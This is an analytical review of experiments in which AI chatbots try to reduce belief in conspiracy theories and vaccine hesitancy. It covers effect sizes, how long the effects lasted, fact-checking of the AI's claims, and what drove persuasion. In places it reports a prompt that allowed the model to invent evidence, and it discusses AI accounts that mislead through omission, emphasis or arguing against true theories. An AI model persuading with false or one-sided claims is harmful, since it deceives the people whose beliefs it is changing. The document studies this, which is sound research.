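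Hornsey, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, gave 743 vaccine sceptics either a fact sheet written to correct myths or three rounds of conversation with ChatGPT. The conversation reduced confidence in people's own sceptical beliefs by 6.4 percent and their intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3 percent, while the fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9 percent. However, both reduced agreement with misinformation about the COVID-19 vaccine by more than 6 percent, and neither significantly changed people's attitude to vaccines in general. The chatbot was better at answering a person's own objection, but a fact sheet may be enough for common myths.

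An experiment on climate change had a similar result. Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation about climate change or climate action, and 1,947 named one. Some thought climate change had natural causes, while others felt overwhelmed by the problem or worried about the cost of climate policies. A conversation with a language model reduced people's conviction in their reservation. A standard message about the scientific consensus did not, perhaps because it doesn't address the worries of someone who already accepts the science but is concerned about the cost. Both made people's general attitudes more favourable to climate action, but the conversation had a larger effect.

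The chatbot had no such advantage in a trial on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child had not had the vaccine, or who were unsure. Some parents spent at least three minutes reading their government's material, which was about 600 words long. Others spent at least three minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which either replied in its usual style or kept each message to three sentences. A control group did neither.

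The leaflet increased parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations (0.36 to 0.70). The usual chatbot increased it by 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) and the brief one by 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49). Parents found the usual chatbot more empathetic than the leaflet and spent about 70 seconds longer on it, but it was no more persuasive. In *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools*, Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, told Scheffler that comparing a chatbot to nothing "isn't really a fair test".

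The results probably differ partly because parents' worries about HPV vaccination are fairly predictable. The researchers gave GPT-4o the reason each parent had rated most important on a standard list, and a good leaflet can answer most of the reasons on such a list. A leaflet can't do that for conspiracy theories if half of the supporting claims are each made by only one person. The HPV conversations were also shorter than the 2024 ones, and they aimed to change what parents planned to do, which depends on more than belief. None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a well-written rebuttal of the participant's own conspiracy theory, so they don't show how much a conversation adds to such a rebuttal.

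### How long the changes lasted

In the original Study 1, belief in the treatment group showed no sign of rising again over two months. In most of the later experiments with a follow-up, the effect had shrunk or disappeared by then.

| Study | What changed | Follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabb and colleagues | Belief in an antisemitic theory | 35–44 days | About half |
| Czarnek and colleagues | Reservations and attitudes about climate change | One month | 35–40% |
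| Hornsey and colleagues | Intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine | One month | A smaller effect |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Intention to give a child the HPV vaccine | 45 days | No detectable chatbot effect |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | Confidence in elections (after a course) | Two weeks | About a third |

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers measured persistence. In the antisemitism experiment, average belief in the debunking group fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and had risen only to 70.3 a month later, so four-fifths of the initial fall remained. The lower figure of one half comes from a regression that uses each person's immediate change to predict their later change. Ratings in the control group drifted down over that month, which narrowed the gap between the groups. There is weaker evidence that the improvement in attitudes towards Jews lasted. The same regression suggests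 that about half of it remained, but a direct comparison of the groups after a month found no significant difference.

The election follow-up took place after Trump had won, and confidence rose slightly in the control group too. Stagnaro and colleagues assumed that everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, so their estimate is cautious. In the HPV trial, only 893 of the 1,297 parents answered at 45 days, and the trial could have missed a modest chatbot effect. The leaflet still had a small effect then (0.17 standard deviations), though no group reported more vaccinations.

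The results may also depend on who ran the experiments. David Rand, who co-wrote the 2024 article, helped to write the studies on antisemitism, the two shootings and elections. The teams of Ballot, Hornsey and Sehgal included none of the original authors, and they found smaller effects or no advantage over a leaflet. But all three teams studied health topics, so it is impossible to tell whether the topic or the team made the difference. Independent experiments on classic conspiracy theories, with published figures, would help to separate the two.

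### Reaching committed believers

A chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it. On the public debunking site, Dollman found that only 11.5 percent of those who gave their political affiliation were Republicans or leaned Republican. Even paid participants sometimes leave. In the HPV trial, 72 parents in the two chatbot groups started but did not finish the session, compared with nine in the leaflet group, which was half as large. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had reason to see a chatbot as politically biased were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions.

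A trial in Chinese schools shows that chatbot use can be much higher when the invitation comes from someone people know. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 through their class teachers rather than a survey company. They randomly assigned 180 classes to either two weeks of access to a vaccine chatbot or the usual health promotion, and analysed the answers of 2,671 parents. At least 81 percent of the parents with access used the chatbot, typically in a single session of about three minutes.

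In the chatbot group, 7.1 percent of parents had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent in the control group. Most of these parents had only booked. By the end of the two weeks, 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group had received the vaccine. In the chatbot group, 49 percent of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 percent in the control group.

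However, the chatbot did not significantly change parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. About three-quarters had been willing from the start, and many of their questions were about age limits, costs and appointments. The chatbot may have helped willing parents to act more than it persuaded reluctant ones. Scheffler points out that the trial also cannot show whether ordinary written material would have worked as well. The trial is good evidence that people will use a chatbot outside a paid survey, but it provides little evidence about whether committed opponents would change their minds.

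Paid survey respondents may not hold their beliefs very firmly. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* warns that people who agree with a conspiracy theory in a survey are not necessarily heavily invested in it. Its chatbot only asked believers about their reasons and doubts, and offered no counterevidence. Their belief fell, but no more than that of people who reflected on their own, and the most conspiratorial participants did not change. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues also cite reviews finding that corrections often have less effect, or none, on highly committed believers.

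Debunking with evidence has done better than that, but it also has less effect on some committed people. In the antisemitism experiment, the effect was smaller among the quarter of participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly and among those with the least favourable view of Jews. In the 2024 study, the effect was about half the average among people who considered their theory most important. Being very sure of a theory seems to matter less. In the Trump experiment, the strength of initial belief made no detectable difference, and in the Kirk experiment, people who started out more convinced changed their minds somewhat more. None of these studies recruited activists, so applying the results to them is guesswork.

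The cognitive scientist Kerem Oktar made a related objection in Nautilus. He argued that some beliefs are "functional", meaning they tie a person to a family, religion or political group, and he did not expect information alone to have a large and robust effect on them. He added that people who consider a question unknowable, for example because they think the climate is too complex to study, can dismiss any evidence about it. Costello agreed that a chatbot would not always win over true believers, but said they can change their minds if the evidence is compelling enough.

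The results on antisemitism and elections count against a strong version of Oktar's objection, since both kinds of belief are tied to group identity yet changed substantially. In the two assassination experiments, the amount people changed their beliefs also did not differ reliably by party. Other results fit his view better. ChatGPT had little effect on vaccine sceptics who distrusted institutions, and the climate conversations changed Republicans' minds less than those of Democrats and independents. A direct test would require asking people beforehand which friends or relatives they might lose by changing their minds, which neither the antisemitism nor the election study did.

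## How the accuracy of the AI's claims was checked

These experiments show that AI conversations often lower belief in conspiracy theories, but this doesn't show that the AI's claims were accurate. For the original GPT-4 Turbo dialogues, the direct evidence on accuracy comes from one small check.

### The 128 claims

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to rate all 128 claims the model made in example conversations from 11 major groups of conspiracy theories. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true (99.2 percent), one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias in any of them.

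The researchers called these conversations representative, but neither the article nor its original supplement explains how they chose them, how many they took from each group, or who divided the text into claims. The number of groups is also unclear. Their algorithm found 14, and they compared the change in belief across 12 of them, but the fact-check covered 11.

If the researchers took one conversation from each group, each conversation contained about 12 claims. Roughly 1,250 people in the corrected samples discussed their theory with the model, so at that rate it made about 15,000 claims. The fact-checker saw less than 1 percent of them. The check also left out the 29 percent of theories that were too unusual to fit into any group. The model had probably seen less text about those theories in training, so it may have made more mistakes about them.

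Costello and colleagues also cited a benchmark from the company Vectara, in which only 2.5 percent of GPT-4 Turbo's claims were hallucinations. But that benchmark tests how well models summarise a text they have been given. In the dialogues, the model had to rely on its training, which is harder.

The researchers concluded only that the model's information was "largely accurate". The press release, which Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reproduced, gave the 99.2 percent figure but left out how many claims were checked and that they came from examples. A reader could easily have thought that someone had checked all the conversations.

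The later correction of the data doesn't affect this result much, because the errors Phelan described don't change what the model wrote. The corrected data in the Dryad archive don't include the fact-checker's ratings, but the researchers put the conversations online, so other people could check a larger sample.

### How much a sample of 128 can show

If the 128 claims were a simple random sample of everything the model said, the uncertainty would be easy to calculate. Let *q* be the share of all the model's claims that are true. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the value of *q* at which a result this good would occur only 2.5 percent of the time:

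*q*¹²⁸ + 128 × *q*¹²⁷ × (1 − *q*) = 0.025

The first term is the chance that all 128 claims are true, and the second is the chance that exactly one is not. The solution is about 0.957, so the lower end of the interval is about 95.7 percent. At that accuracy, about one claim in 23 would be false or misleading. A similar calculation gives an upper end of 99.98 percent.

The real uncertainty is larger, because claims from the same conversation are not independent. A model that misunderstands an event may make several false claims about it, as Gemini could when it thought that Charlie Kirk was still alive. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

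effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of claims, *m* is the number per conversation, and *ρ* measures how alike claims from the same conversation are in accuracy, from 0 (no more alike than claims from different conversations) to 1 (all true or all false). With 11 conversations and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 128 claims provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because a sample with a single bad claim can't provide a useful estimate of *ρ*.

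Of the 11 conversations checked, one per group, 10 contained only true claims. The 95% interval for that share runs from 59% to nearly 100%, so the result is consistent with a third of all the conversations containing at least one false or misleading claim.

These calculations don't account for how the researchers selected the conversations. Someone looking for a good example of debunking may prefer a clear and well-argued conversation, and such conversations may also be more accurate than average. Checking more conversations chosen the same way wouldn't solve this problem. A better check would draw conversations at random, include the unusual theories, and have at least two fact-checkers rate each claim independently.

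The 128 checked claims are still good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo did not routinely invent facts when debunking common theories, but much weaker evidence that its accuracy was 99 percent rather than, say, 95 percent.

### Automated fact-checking

Later studies produced far too many claims for people to check. Hackenburg and colleagues had more than 91,000 political conversations to check, so they automated the work in two steps. First, GPT-4o extracted 466,769 fact-checkable claims from the AI's messages. From a sentence such as "Rents rose by 9 percent last year, so the government has failed tenants", it should extract the figure for rents but not the judgment about the government.

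A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and gave a short justification with links to any sources it had used. The average rating was 77. The researchers counted claims rated above 50 as accurate, and 81 percent of the claims met that standard.

To test GPT-4o's fact-checking, the researchers had two professional fact-checkers evaluate 198 messages. GPT-4o's counts of the claims in each message correlated at 0.87 with the fact-checkers' counts, and its accuracy ratings correlated at 0.84 with theirs (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.88). A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear match, so the method is fairly good at telling more accurate material from less accurate material.

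But a high correlation does not show that the average rating is right. If people rate three claims 90, 70 and 50, and the AI rates them 70, 50 and 30, the correlation is perfect. Yet if a claim must be rated above 50 to count as accurate, people count two claims as accurate and the AI counts only one. The researchers also chose messages to vary in accuracy. This is a sensible way to test the method, but it tends to increase the correlation, because it is easier to agree about very good and very bad claims than about those in between.

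All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, while the study compared 19 models. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method works equally well on the others, some of which made far more claims per conversation.

### Why accuracy rates from different studies are not comparable

In their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues used a different automated method. A smaller model from the GPT-5 family extracted the claims and sorted them by type. The researchers kept only concrete, checkable claims that supported the side the AI had been told to argue for. Sonar Pro, a web-searching model from Perplexity, then rated their accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers relied on an earlier study, about persuading voters, as evidence that Sonar Pro's ratings match those of professional fact-checkers.

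| Study | Claims included | Who rated them | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | All claims in example conversations | One professional fact-checker | True, misleading or false | 99.2% true |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | All fact-checkable claims | GPT-4o with web search | 0–100, accurate above 50 | 81% accurate |
| Costello and colleagues, 2026 | Concrete claims supporting the AI's side | Sonar Pro | 0–100, false below 40 | 4.5% false when standard GPT-4o debunked |

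The choice of cut-off alone can make a large difference to the reported accuracy. If ten claims were rated 95, 95, 90, 90, 85, 80, 60, 45, 45 and 20, 70 percent of them would be accurate under the 2025 cut-off. Under the 2026 cut-off, 10 percent would be false, which a reader might take to mean that 90 percent are accurate. A human fact-checker with three categories might call the two claims rated 45 misleading.

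The error rate also depends on what counts as a claim. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 passed the filters. If two of 35 claims are false, the error rate is 6 percent. If the filters remove 23 true but trivial claims, such as the date of the moon landing, the same two errors make up 17 percent of the remaining 12.

Topics also differ in difficulty. Writers have spent decades refuting claims about the Kennedy assassination, whereas a debate about British housing or tax policy may depend on recent statistics that a model reproduces poorly. So the gap between 99.2 and 81 percent doesn't show that political persuasion made models less accurate. Comparisons within one study are more reliable because they use the same method to rate both sides. A web-searching model may still more easily confirm a claim that debunks a famous theory, since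 many websites make the same claim.

The 4.5 percent is still a useful second estimate of how often the model makes false claims when debunking. It comes from roughly 400 conversations in which the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. At 12.6 claims per conversation, that is about one false claim in every two conversations. GPT-4 Turbo may have done better without that permission, but for debunking, assuming a few false claims per hundred seems more cautious than assuming fewer than one.

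### What a claim-by-claim check misses

Even perfect ratings of every claim would miss much of what makes an argument honest, including whether it leaves out facts a believer would want to know. For example, an AI could correctly state that the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into Kennedy's death, concluded in 1964 that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. If it didn't mention that a committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy, its account would be one-sided but contain no false claims. A fair account would also mention that the committee's main evidence, a sound recording, did not stand up to later scientific review.

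Emphasis can mislead in a similar way. If a believer gives one strong reason and three weak ones, a model that answers the weak ones at length and the strong one in half a sentence will seem to have answered them all. The fact-checker found no political bias, but bias often appears in the choice of facts, and rating each fact separately would not detect it.

A model's replies can also overstate how certain the evidence is, even when every fact in them is correct. This could happen in a conversation like Dollman's, about the disputed origin of COVID-19.

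Finally, true claims may not support the conclusion. The difficulty of keeping a secret among thousands of people is a good argument against a faked moon landing. But it is only weak evidence against the theory of one participant in the 2024 experiments, who suspected the royal family of having Princess Diana killed and had already written that few people would have needed to know.

The 2024 fact-checker could rate a claim as misleading, which may catch some of these problems when they occur within a single statement. The 2026 method is less likely to catch them because its filters remove inferences and statements about how much anyone knows. Such statements are hard to check, so removing them makes the ratings more reliable, but it also removes the statements where overconfidence and bad reasoning would appear. The method therefore measures the accuracy of claims well but provides little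 information about paltering.

### Theories that were true

Conclusion accuracy has to be checked differently, because it depends on whether the theory itself is true. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers checked the participants' theories with the same kind of web-based check they used for the claims. It rated 91 percent of the theories false (below 40), 2 percent true (60 or above), and the rest in between. A model that argued against every theory would therefore usually have been right, but only because participants mostly named false ones.

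Only the 2024 experiments directly tested what happens when the model argues against a true theory. In Study 2, GPT-4 Turbo rated the plausibility of each participant's theory on a five-point scale and put 1.2 percent in the most plausible category. The researchers read these and found that all of them described real conspiracies, such as MK Ultra and ECHELON, an international surveillance programme.

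Among the people who named these theories, belief ended 6.5 points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −39.4 to 52.5 points, because these people made up only 1.2 percent of the sample, fewer than 20 people divided between two groups. The result is compatible with no effect, a large increase in belief, or a fall three times as large as the average for Study 2, so it can't show that the model leaves true beliefs intact.

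Costello and colleagues also report that the effect on true theories differed significantly from the effect on other theories, by 20.6 points (8.0 to 33.1). This interval is much narrower than the one for the true theories alone, although a difference between two groups should include the uncertainty about both. This is possibly because the comparison used the variation in the whole sample to estimate the uncertainty for this small group. In any case, the p-value of .001 deserves little weight. These figures predate the correction, for which the researchers repeated the analysis, but the group is too small for any reanalysis to make the result precise.

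The AI seemed to reduce belief more when the theory was less plausible. Belief fell by 16.3 points (11.4 to 21.2) for the least plausible theories, which made up 30 percent of the sample. For the second most plausible category, a mixture of true statements and harmless conspiracies that made up 6 percent, belief fell by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Study 1 also tested how well participants could tell true conspiracy theories from false ones. Alongside the 15 well-known theories, they rated three true ones, about MK Ultra, the tobacco industry and Operation Northwoods, a rejected American military plan to stage attacks and blame Cuba. The researchers subtracted each person's belief in the false theories from their belief in the true ones. The resulting score improved by 1.5 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (−0.04 to 2.95), a difference just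 short of statistical significance.

Despite that small improvement, the conversations may have made people somewhat more sceptical of conspiracies in general, including real ones. Belief in the well-known theories that participants had not discussed fell by about 4.7 points relative to the control group. If the gap between belief in true and false theories widened by only 1.5 points, belief in the true ones probably fell too, by roughly 3 points. This is a rough calculation because the two figures come from different statistical models.

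Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works, says the public version of the chatbot explains why a theory is unlikely or untrue, unless the theory is "provably true". The experiments provide little evidence that the chatbot makes this exception. GPT-4 Turbo picked out the true theories, so the test covered only conspiracies that the model classified as plausible. A true theory that the model classifies as false is more dangerous, because the model could argue against it with apparently good evidence. Researchers could test this with conspiracies that came to light only after the model's training data ended.

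## Whether evidence or rapport changed people's minds

The fact-checks suggest that most of what the AI told people was true, but those claims may not be what changed their minds. The AI in the 2024 experiments was also patient and polite, took participants' theories seriously and answered at length. If these qualities persuaded people, an AI could do the same with true facts, false ones or none at all. If people were instead persuaded by evidence, an AI would need to offer some, but it would still be unclear whether that evidence has to be true.

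In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues report two experiments, with 2,193 American adults in total, on why the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Both experiments closely followed the 2024 procedure.

### Four explanations

The content explanation is the same as the tailoring hypothesis, which holds that the AI persuades participants by answering their own reasons for believing with evidence and argument. If this is correct, a human who knew as much could be just as persuasive.

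The source explanation is that people defer to an AI because they think it is neutral or objective. In 2024, participants read that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. Many people also assume that machines are more objective than humans, an assumption psychologists call the machine heuristic. If the source explanation is right, the same arguments would be less persuasive coming from a person.

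The interaction explanation is that the conversation itself changes people's minds. A chatbot is private and courteous, which may make people less defensive, and several rounds of replies let it gradually overcome their objections. Some human methods of persuasion may also work this way. In deep canvassing, for example, campaigners hold long, non-judgmental conversations with voters, and the changes in attitude last unusually long.

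The measurement explanation is that part of the change comes from how the researchers measured belief. Participants wrote out their reasons before they rated the theory, and doing so can make people notice gaps in their reasons. The sentence they rated also often included their evidence. If it read "The moon landing was staged, as the waving flag shows," a believer who learned that a rod held the flag out might lower the rating and still think the landing was staged.

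### Removing one feature at a time

In Study 1, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,290 conspiracy believers to one of eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. The baseline version copied the 2024 treatment, and each of the others changed one feature. If a feature was responsible for the effect, belief should fall much less without it.

| Version | What changed | Fall in belief, in points (95% confidence interval) | Share who went from above 50 to below it |
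|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | 16.5% |
| Inform only | The model had to inform, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | 17.5% |
| Short replies | The model had to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | 19.5% |
| Debate | Participants read that they and the AI would debate the theory | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | 15.0% |
| Disclosed aim | Participants read that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | 14.8% |
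| Plain statement | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) | 19.0% |
| Early rating | Participants rated the theory before giving their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) | 20.3% |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | 5.7% |

Belief fell by 10.9 points in the baseline version, less than the falls of about 16 and 18 points in 2024. The relevant comparison here is between versions, and only the no-facts version differed detectably from the baseline.

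The plain-statement and early-rating versions are strong evidence against the measurement explanation. Belief fell about as much when the rated sentence contained only the theory, so participants were not merely conceding a detail. People who rated their belief early started at about the same level as the baseline group (82.5 and 80.5 points), which suggests that writing out their evidence had not distorted the initial ratings.

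In the inform-only version, the model's task was to give accurate information about the state of the evidence, including why the participant's claims were true or false and what this implied about the theory. The model still argued against most theories because the evidence was against them, and it was as persuasive as a model told to persuade.

Shortening the model's replies didn't weaken the effect either. The short replies averaged 588 words and 18 factual claims per conversation, compared with 1,226 words and 26 claims in the baseline. So the baseline version probably didn't work by overwhelming participants with information. But the short replies still contained plenty of information, with more claims per 100 words than the long ones.

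The debate and disclosed-aim versions were meant to test whether the AI had to appear neutral, but they only added a sentence or two to the standard instructions, so participants still read that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental". The results show that people can change their minds even when they know the AI is trying to persuade them, but they are weaker evidence of how people would respond to an AI they regard as biased.

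### Persuasion without facts

For the no-facts version, the researchers told GPT-4 to say clearly that it considered the theory false, but to avoid counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations and any other appeal to reason. The model used stories, metaphors and feelings instead. One participant suspected the US government of organising the September 11 attacks. The model told them to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and said that letting go of unsupported claims would honour them. That participant's belief stayed at 60. The model also compared the moon-landing theory to a thrilling film and praised what people can achieve together.

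These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell 7.2 points less than in the baseline (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4). A 95% credible interval has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions.

Study 1 had no group that talked about something else, so the figures include whatever change would have happened anyway. In Study 2, that change was 1.4 points. Subtracting it from both figures leaves 9.5 points for the baseline and 2.4 for the no-facts version. By this rough estimate, the model was about three-quarters less persuasive when it could not argue from evidence.

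Some people changed their minds substantially anyway. One participant's belief that the government was hiding the truth about UFOs fell from 85 to 10 after GPT-4 compared such mysteries to childhood stories of hidden treasure. The model also sometimes broke its instructions by making a gentle argument. It asked someone who believed in an ancient secret group to think how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, and then to imagine keeping one across the world for centuries. That person's belief fell from 75 to 50. If such lapses were common, the no-facts figure of 3.8 points overstates the effect of stories and sympathy alone.

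### How small a difference the experiment could detect

The other six comparisons are less conclusive than they may look in the table, because each version had only 127 to 164 participants. A real difference from the baseline had to be about 6 or 7 points, or 53 to 63 percent of the baseline effect, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. A feature that contributed a third of the effect would probably have gone undetected.

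Costello and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of the effect each version was likely to retain. All six had at least a 97 percent probability of retaining at least half of it. Four had at least a 95 percent probability of retaining at least three-quarters, but that probability was 84 percent for the version with the early rating and only 68 percent for the version that disclosed the AI's aim. Telling people about the AI's purpose may well have reduced its influence somewhat.

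Pooling the six versions gives a more precise estimate, but only of their average effect. Belief fell by 0.6 points more than in the baseline, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 3.3, so it is unlikely that most of these features contributed much on their own. But one feature could make up for the loss of another. If a warm tone and a long reply each make people receptive, removing only one changes little. The researchers did not test this by removing several features at once.

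### One message instead of a conversation

Study 2 tested whether people needed a conversation. Costello and colleagues gave 903 believers either the usual three rounds, this time with OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.2, or a single message from the same model that answered their reasons for believing. A control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic. The single message was a written rebuttal of the participant's own theory, a comparison that the experiments with leaflets lacked.

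| | Conversation | Single message | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief | 14.6 points | 11.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Share who went from above 50 to below it | 23.1% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| Factual claims by the AI, on average | 44 | 19 | – |
| Share who dropped out | 5.1% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

Compared with the control group, the conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points (9.7 to 16.5) and the message by 10.3 points (6.9 to 13.7). The message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 percent. The conversation was very probably more effective, but there is only a 7 percent chance that its advantage was more than 5 points.

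Even that small advantage may have little to do with dialogue. The three-round conversation contained more than twice as many claims as the message, so its participants also saw more evidence. To isolate the effect of dialogue, the researchers would have needed a longer message with as much evidence as the whole conversation. More participants also dropped out of the conversation than out of the message condition. When the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had kept their original belief, the effects were 12.5 and 10.3 points.

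The Study 2 result is a serious problem for the interaction explanation, because a single message can't wear anyone down or build a relationship over several turns. A message can still be polite and show that the writer has read the participant's reasons, so Study 2 doesn't rule out every kind of rapport. But the AI seems to help mainly by writing, within seconds, a good rebuttal of whatever theory a stranger names.

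### What the AI wrote

To see which kinds of argument were associated with belief change, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the AI's first message in each Study 1 conversation on 16 persuasive strategies, such as finding common ground, citing credible sources and pointing out inconsistencies. They then reduced the 16 strategies to five groups using principal component analysis, a statistical method that combines ratings that tend to rise and fall together.

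The two middle columns of the table show, in standard deviations, how much more or less the model used each group of strategies than it did in the baseline. The last column shows how much further belief fell when a message scored one standard deviation higher on that group, holding the version and the other four groups constant.

| Strategies | Inform only | No facts | Further fall in belief, in points (95% confidence interval) |
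|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | −0.2 | −1.9 | 4.9 (2.3 to 7.3) |
| Sources and experts | −0.3 | −0.8 | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.2) |
| Rapport and common ground | −1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 (−2.2 to 1.9) |
| Stories and metaphors | +0.1 | +1.8 | −1.1 (−2.9 to 0.8) |
| Harms and empathy | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.8 (−2.6 to 0.9) |

The middle columns contain the best evidence on rapport. When the model only had to inform, it used far less rapport but about as much evidence as usual, and belief fell as much as in the baseline. In the no-facts version, the model used the usual amount of rapport but much less evidence, and belief hardly fell. Because the researchers assigned people to these versions at random, differences between participants are unlikely to explain the results.

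The last column shows the same pattern but offers weaker support, because nobody randomly assigned how much evidence each message contained. A model can offer more evidence when a theory is plainly false, and plainly false theories may be easier to give up for other reasons. Messages with more evidence would then be followed by larger drops in belief even if the evidence had no effect.

"Facts and evidence" is also a slightly misleading name. The ratings that count most towards this group are for alternative explanations, logical inconsistencies and conflicting evidence, so it mainly measures how directly the AI rebutted the participant. In a separate analysis, GPT-4.1 extracted about 58,000 individual claims from the two studies, and Gemini 3 Flash sorted them by type. Close to half of the claims in Study 1 were specific and checkable, such as that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along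 its top edge.

Belief did not change more in conversations with more of these specific claims. Each additional claim was associated with a difference of −0.003 points (−0.10 to 0.09). Reasoning about what would follow if the theory were true was associated with more change. When the share of such claims was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by a further 1.5 points (0.4 to 2.6). One such claim is that a faked moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. The same increase in the share of moral and political claims was associated with 2.0 points less change.

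These are correlations too, but they help explain why short replies worked so well. Once the AI has given the facts that answer someone's reasons for believing, more facts may add little. Political persuasion seems to differ, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to supply large amounts of facts and evidence was the most effective strategy on British political issues.

### What participants said had persuaded them

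At the end of Study 1, participants whose belief rating had fallen explained what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments, and the others explained why they had not been convinced. GPT-4o coded 1,058 of these answers from the versions that allowed facts. People whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own points. Far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness, and about 5 percent said a large conspiracy would be hard to hide.

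Participants who had not changed their minds often wanted more evidence too. One wrote, "I wanted their sources." Some complained that the AI repeated itself or defended an official story, and others rejected AI altogether or found it cold. A few said they agreed with the AI, although it had argued against them.

People noticed when the AI avoided their arguments in the no-facts conversations. Of those participants, 24 percent called it superficial or off topic, compared with 4 percent in the other versions, and only 5 percent praised its evidence or logic, compared with 35 percent.

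However, people are often poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone asked what was persuasive about the AI's comments will probably mention an argument, even if the AI's patience mattered more. GPT-4o also had information about whether each person's belief had fallen, which could have influenced how it coded the answers. The answers fit the experimental results, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

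### Whether people deferred to the AI

Testing the source explanation requires a different experiment, one that keeps the arguments the same and changes only their apparent source. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin and colleagues ran such an experiment with 955 Americans, who had two rounds of conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". For half of each group, the model wrote in a more human style.

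Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other claims that most experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The study had no control group, so some of these drops may be regression to the mean, but that would not hide a difference between the labels.

Participants in the expert group were told that they were talking to an "expert", but not that the expert was human. In their comments afterwards, 45 percent described the speaker as a person, 21 percent suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. The label also suggested both a human and a specialist. If people trust a human less than an AI but a specialist more than a layperson, the two effects could cancel out. More participants dropped out in the expert group (47.5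 percent, compared with 42.7 percent), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief.

Esther Boissin, the lead researcher, told Dolan (2025) in an interview for *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that the source had not been a limiting factor in this setting. It may still matter in other settings.

Whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI did matter in the experiment on COVID-19 theories by Ballot and colleagues. They told participants in one group that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, none of them an obvious authority on vaccines. Belief fell by 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2) more in that group than among people who knew they were talking to an AI, although the same model wrote the replies under the same instructions. Participants also considered the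 supposed human more neutral and less threatening to their freedom to decide, the opposite of what the machine heuristic predicts.

This difference may be partly an artefact. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been more trusting in general. Participants also rated the speaker's neutrality after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have rated it higher. But even if the difference is entirely real, it is evidence against the source explanation, since the AI label made the arguments less persuasive.

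### Trust in AI

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more. Costello and colleagues combined Study 2 with the two 2024 experiments, for a total of 2,594 participants who had rated their trust in new AI technologies from 1 to 7 before the conversation. Each extra point of trust was associated with a persuasive effect 2.1 points larger (1.1 to 3.2). The effect was 10.7 points for people one standard deviation below average trust, 14.1 at the average and 17.4 for people one standard deviation above it.

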